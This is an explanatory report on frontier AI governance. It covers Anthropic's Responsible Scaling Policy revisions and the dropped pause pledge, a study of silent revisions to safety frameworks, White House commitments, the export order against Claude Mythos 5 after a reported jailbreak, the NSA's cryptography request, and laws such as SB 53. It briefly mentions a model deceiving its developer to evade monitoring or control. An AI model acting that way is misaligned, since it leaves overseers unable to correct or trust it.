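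SaferAI acknowledges that the scores have limits. They involve judgment, and they record whether a commitment appears in the document, which is weak evidence that the commitment is good or that the company keeps it. A company could raise its score by writing a longer framework and changing nothing else, while one with strong but unpublished procedures would score poorly. The low scores are better evidence about what outsiders can hold a company to than about how dangerous its models are.

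### The pause commitment before version 3.0

Anthropic once advertised its pause commitment prominently. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, described the company's policy as a set of protocols it was adopting unilaterally. Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part was the commitment to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

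In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened this exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

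Version 2.0 weakened the main promise as well. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its leaders could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.0 and its minor updates did keep a more specific promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the security around it.

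Anthropic was more open about some smaller failures. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It said the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed a requirement at about the time the requirement began to apply. The document still opened by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

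### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Holden Karnofsky led the work. The new version distinguishes between what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several old promises are now recommendations for the industry.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or hold back the model, with an exception for reckless rivals | No general promise to pause; Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead |
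| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a future threshold | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Make an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap |
| A rival with better safeguards | No general promise | Make a significant effort to match them at comparable cost |
| Reports on overall risk | Occasional | Every three to six months |

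Anthropic's remaining promise to delay is narrow. It applies when the company has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it does not cover a close race, when a company is most tempted to compromise on safety.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports assess the total risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. METR examined these reports in its recent reviews of Anthropic. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic says that the goals are not binding and that it will grade its own progress.

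Version 3.0 therefore gives outsiders more information about what Anthropic is doing but less basis for objecting to it. Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that the risk from AI was unacceptably high and still justify releasing a model. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the model is extremely capable and the published version is heavily redacted, although Anthropic has commissioned reviews that were not required.

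### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the rewrite was that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it was, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

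Anthropic had also hoped that a company reaching a threshold would alert governments, which would then impose safeguards on everyone. It wrote that politics had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

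These reasons rest on the argument that a pause by one company could leave the world in more danger, because the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. On this view, if Anthropic stops while its competitors continue, the technology still advances, with less careful companies in the lead, and Anthropic loses its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

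Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real and that a company that must pause at a threshold has a reason to deny reaching it. Even before version 3.0, they doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their first reaction to the new version was negative, but they came to think that admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

Other people felt misled. Many had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The footnote is a partial defence, because anyone who read it knew the promise depended on rivals. But Anthropic's summary in version 2.2 did not mention this condition, and it is fair to judge a company by a simple promise it benefits from. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy models whose risks it could not keep below its limits. Version 3.0 is hard to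 reconcile with that pledge, even though it let each company set its own limits.

The competition argument depends on what a pause would accomplish. Williams and Freund note that a pause by a leading developer would be a believable sign of danger, because the developer would give up a lot by pausing, and might push governments to act. A report announcing a high risk alongside a new product is much less alarming. Amodei himself maintains that Anthropic's example changes how rivals behave. If that is true of practices that require little sacrifice, it may also be true of those that require a lot, though rivals have much more to gain from ignoring the latter.

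Anthropic's effect on the speed of the AI race also matters. Mowshowitz objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic induces others both to race towards superintelligence and to copy its safety practices. If he is right that those practices are inadequate, spreading them does not justify speeding up the race.

Any developer can make the competition argument, which is its most obvious weakness. Two of Anthropic's rivals had already written similar exceptions into their frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. If every company's promise depends on the least careful company, none of the promises will hold when that company goes ahead. Williams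 and Freund conclude that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

They also feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse. Six weeks after it appeared, Meta changed its rule for models that cross its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta would still have to reduce the risk before release. There is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

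### Later versions and a voluntary delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. None of the company's notes on these versions mentions restoring the pause commitment.

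Anthropic has kept moving its thresholds as models approached them. Some of these changes were reasonable because they replaced definitions that had proved unclear, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become milder. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under version 3.0 of its safety framework, this calls for work on the roadmap's goals rather than a pause.

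Anthropic has met some of those goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system had to match everything that participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty had found, a demanding and fairly specific target. An earlier goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects, which Anthropic did by April. The company judges its own success in both cases.

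Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

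The delay counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, since Anthropic evidently thought it could accept losing six weeks without waiting for its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, although one morning's trading proves little. But a six-week delay is far from an open-ended stop, and no rule required the delay. Anthropic's managers now decide whether it pauses. Outsiders also can't check when training would otherwise have begun, unless an embedded evaluator sees the plans and is allowed to publish them.

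### Measuring silent revisions

The pause commitment was famous, so people noticed when it was removed. A framework also contains dozens of less prominent promises, and it takes hours to compare two versions and find out what happened to them. Most people rely instead on the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu's September 2026 study measures how much those accounts leave out.

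Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

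Zhu then classified each change by what a reader could learn from the developer's account alone. A change is *announced* if the reader can tell that this commitment changed and in which direction, as with "Do not release" in Meta's changelog. It is *partly announced* if the reader can identify the commitment, or its type, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". A change is *silent* if the account does not point to it at all. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

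The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Here *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent changes and *P* the number of partly announced changes. The strict form counts a vague hint as no announcement, while the lenient form gives the developer credit for it.

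Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 31 per cent. Anthropic's account of the revision was the longest in the study, at more than 14,000 words, but it explained the reasons for the rewrite without listing the changes one by one.

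Anthropic announced some of the changes, including the removal of the pause, but not others. It stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, which the account did not connect with those commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
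|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
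| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so no rate can be calculated for them. In June 2026 xAI removed a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a particular test and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk. Readers could learn of this change only by comparing the documents.

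Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the 173 new commitments as material changes lowers that share to slightly under half. Neither figure measures how much protection the companies added or gave up, because both give trivial and vital commitments equal weight.

Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings had no clear announcement, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the figures are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent, so developers mostly described weakenings vaguely instead of omitting them. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be most eager to describe what they added.

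The main limitation is that no second human coded the data. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. The reliability checks used two other Claude models. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose policy is the most revised in the collection. These models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on which were announced. On the second question their agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

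Most of those disagreements were about whether a change counted as announced or partly announced. The lenient rate was also sensitive to the coding. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49 per cent. The finding that accounts omit or blur a large share of changes looks sound, but the exact percentages do not deserve much weight. There is also no comparison with other industries to show whether these rates are unusual.

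Zhu recommends that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, comes close to doing this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, including version 3.1, which it described as making two minor clarifications and some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes in that version, four of which weakened the framework. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

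## Government requests and executive orders

The Seoul deadline worked even though no law required companies to meet it. A year earlier, the White House had used the same method to persuade companies to sign eight commitments on AI safety. Since then, the US government has ordered AI companies to report on their training and to cut off customers, each time under a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. It has also reportedly asked them to stop a line of research. Officials can make such requests and orders in days, while a safety law usually takes years. But outsiders have struggled to check what the government obtained, and later officials can undo those results just as quickly.

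### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could release a new model without having to meet any of the text's commitments. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

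*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 |
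| Security of model weights | Guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Marking AI content | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 |

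A company scored one on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the text described, and zero if the researchers found no such evidence. They ignored leaks and press reports. A zero therefore doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, especially as only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on this, and the other five averaged just over 50 per cent.

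Some of those zeros have innocent explanations. A company may keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers, and Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely don't develop their own models. Meta, another of the 11, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, though the commitment still applied to weights it had not released. Even so, the companies had told the public they would protect their weights, and for most of them the public could not check whether they did.

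The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Much of what they promised was already under way. OpenAI, for example, had published a system card for GPT-4 and let ARC Evals test the model months before July 2023. The pledge more likely affected information sharing. Five days after the first companies signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and information sharing. They had probably planned it earlier, but promising the president that they would set up or join such a forum gave them a reason to finish setting it up.

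The forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers. This is partly because two of the scoring indicators concern having a forum and using it to share information on risks. The members also build the kind of model the White House had in mind when it drafted the text.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. Nobody had the job of monitoring them, and it was often unclear from the wording what would count as keeping them. They suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. This would be a small burden for a company, and it would supply the missing evidence on whether the commitments caused companies to act differently, as far as companies can be believed about their own motives.

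### Biden's reporting duties

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that imposed duties on private companies. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose such duties only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section of the act lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

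Biden's order applied to any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A machine doing a billion billion calculations a second would need about three years to do that many. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

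A company above the threshold had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, how it protected the training and the model weights, and the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report vital information, especially the results of safety tests. It did not release the reports, so people outside the government don't know how many companies reported, what they disclosed or whether any official acted on it. In September the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed.

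President Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This ended the instruction to collect reports from AI developers and left the unfinished reporting rule with no prospect of being completed. Opponents had argued that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, a law about wartime production, to regulate software, and no court had settled the question. The Act remains in force, and another president could try to use it the same way.

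Trump did not cancel the voluntary commitments, and he had no power to, because they belonged to the companies. They are formally still in place, while the duty backed by a criminal penalty lasted less than 15 months. Their formal survival doesn't show that they were more durable in practice. The Biden officials who had said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities lost their jobs. The evidence that Wang and colleagues scored stops three weeks before the change of government, so it can't show whether the companies behaved differently after the officials they had made the promises to were gone.

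Later events give some reason for doubt. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House public reporting and outside red-teaming. In the spring of 2025, within months of the change of government, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI dropped a promise on outside testing.

### The order to cut off Claude Mythos 5

Trump's first attempt to see frontier models early was voluntary. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a framework for developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. Companies can choose whether to take part, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). They would also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get a model before everyone else.

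A week later Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted partners could use Mythos with some of those safeguards removed.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, used either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

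The order seems to have started as a request. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Anthropic's account and that of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, while Anthropic thought it had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that rival models could find without a jailbreak.

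Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not mention an earlier request. It says the government had offered only spoken evidence of the problem, and warns that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive had argued for such a power days before, provided that it was based on outside assessment and included protection against political favouritism.

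There was reason to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, which was still in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The security concern may still have been real, but officials had published neither a standard nor their evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether safety or the feud had motivated the order.

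### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on export control law. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security notes that the department had used such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

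The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the letter's legal basis odd. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

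The harder question is whether anything was exported. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer who sends questions to Anthropic's servers receives only answers, not the weights or code, and the Commerce Department has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

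Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training the copy on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, recover the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs.

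Rozenshtein is more generous to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. On one reading, an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool is itself controlled technology. That would justify a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, a factual question the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

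The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the AI company began restoring access the next day.

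The state had shown that it could withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening, a power that no outside evaluator or customer has. It is less clear what developers were supposed to learn from this. Anthropic had followed the norm of outside testing by letting the US government, the British institute and private testers attack Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but it still lost its product.

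At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he admitted other departments had not reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require them to.

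When asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the June executive order. This gives developers good reason to share their models early, so the norm of showing them to the government may well hold for as long as this administration wants it to, though it is voluntary only on paper. Rost judges an arrangement's legitimacy by whether it gives public reasons that the people it binds could reasonably accept. A confidential letter with a doubtful legal basis does badly on that test, whether or not the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed.

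### The reported request to stop code-breaking research

The next confrontation concerned the companies' unreleased research. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

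The New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported the next day that the NSA had gone further in private. Weeks earlier, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). No one has identified a statute behind the request or a penalty for refusing it, although both companies knew by then what an export control letter could do.

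On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods. They defended the research as the way to give defenders time, citing the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser.

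Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. She welcomes coordination with security agencies because the owners of a vulnerable system need time to fix it. She opposes slowing discovery because people trust an encryption method when experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is common among cryptographers.

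The companies' experience supports her on one point. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third might too, and a pause in San Francisco would not prevent that. The case for a pause depends more on theft. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power. The case is stronger if a spy is more likely to copy the method than a rival is to rediscover it, because every further month of research adds to what there is to steal. Outsiders have no good way to estimate how likely either is.

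Goldwasser's argument also fits open research better than this episode. The scrutiny she praises comes from independent experts who read one another's work, and they can't read findings that two companies and the NSA keep to themselves. The companies settled on something like responsible disclosure in computer security, so professional custom seems to have shaped the outcome at least as much as the reported request did.

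It is still unclear whether the companies refused the request, partly followed it or quietly obeyed for a while. VandeHei writes that the administration asked for a pause and that it is uncertain whether every laboratory complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Under the joint statement, the companies will not reveal exactly when they made their discoveries, which rules out the most obvious way to check whether the work stopped.

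VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the American state already influences releases far more than its published rules suggest. A developer might then attribute a delay to its own caution when an official had told it to wait, and the public would wrongly credit the developer.

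## Laws in the United States, the European Union and China

Officials sent both the June 2026 order to Anthropic and the reported request on code-breaking in private, so the public learned of them from leaks and company statements. Laws, by contrast, are public. Since 2023, China, the European Union and three American states have adopted binding rules for AI developers. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require documents that developers already published. The EU's rules do the same and also allow a regulator to inspect and withdraw models. China makes companies submit AI services to officials before public release, mainly to keep out forbidden content.

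| Law | Main duties apply to | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general and a new office for AI |
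| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours | Same as New York | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
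| China's generative AI rules, since August 2023 | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | No single deadline | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) points out. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute put it above the European threshold and below the American one. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, while the American maximum is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every ten minutes.

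### California's second attempt

California first tried a stricter law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses that August. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

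OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, Newsom was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, he objected to singling out models by size, because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

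Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and differs mainly in what it requires of developers above that threshold. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their report favoured transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then built the report's findings into SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

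Legislators weakened SB 53 before it reached the governor. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the drafts, shows that an earlier version required annual independent audits from 2030 and a safety protocol that described the developer's tests "in specific detail". Legislators removed the audit requirement and replaced the detailed protocol with a framework describing how the developer "approaches" testing and other matters.

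### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature codified an existing practice. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must now write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and risks from models that only the company's staff use.

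Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information, so a company that already published thorough system cards would have to change little. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, which it could no longer do unless the model fell below the threshold.

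Other duties were new. A large developer must:

- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
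- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

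The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government copied a frontier model, the developer might owe California no report until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

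SB 53 helps the state verify developers' safety claims more than it helps the public. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal model use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized annual summary. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

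*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general design of SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and produces evidence for later laws. The report acknowledges that important choices remain, such as how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. One of its writers has since joined the office that receives those reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

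### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

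Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced nearly all the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with that of California's law. The final version has no ban on releasing dangerous models, cuts the maximum penalties by 90% and takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead of 90 days after becoming law. It also repeats California's finding that frameworks were already a voluntary best practice.

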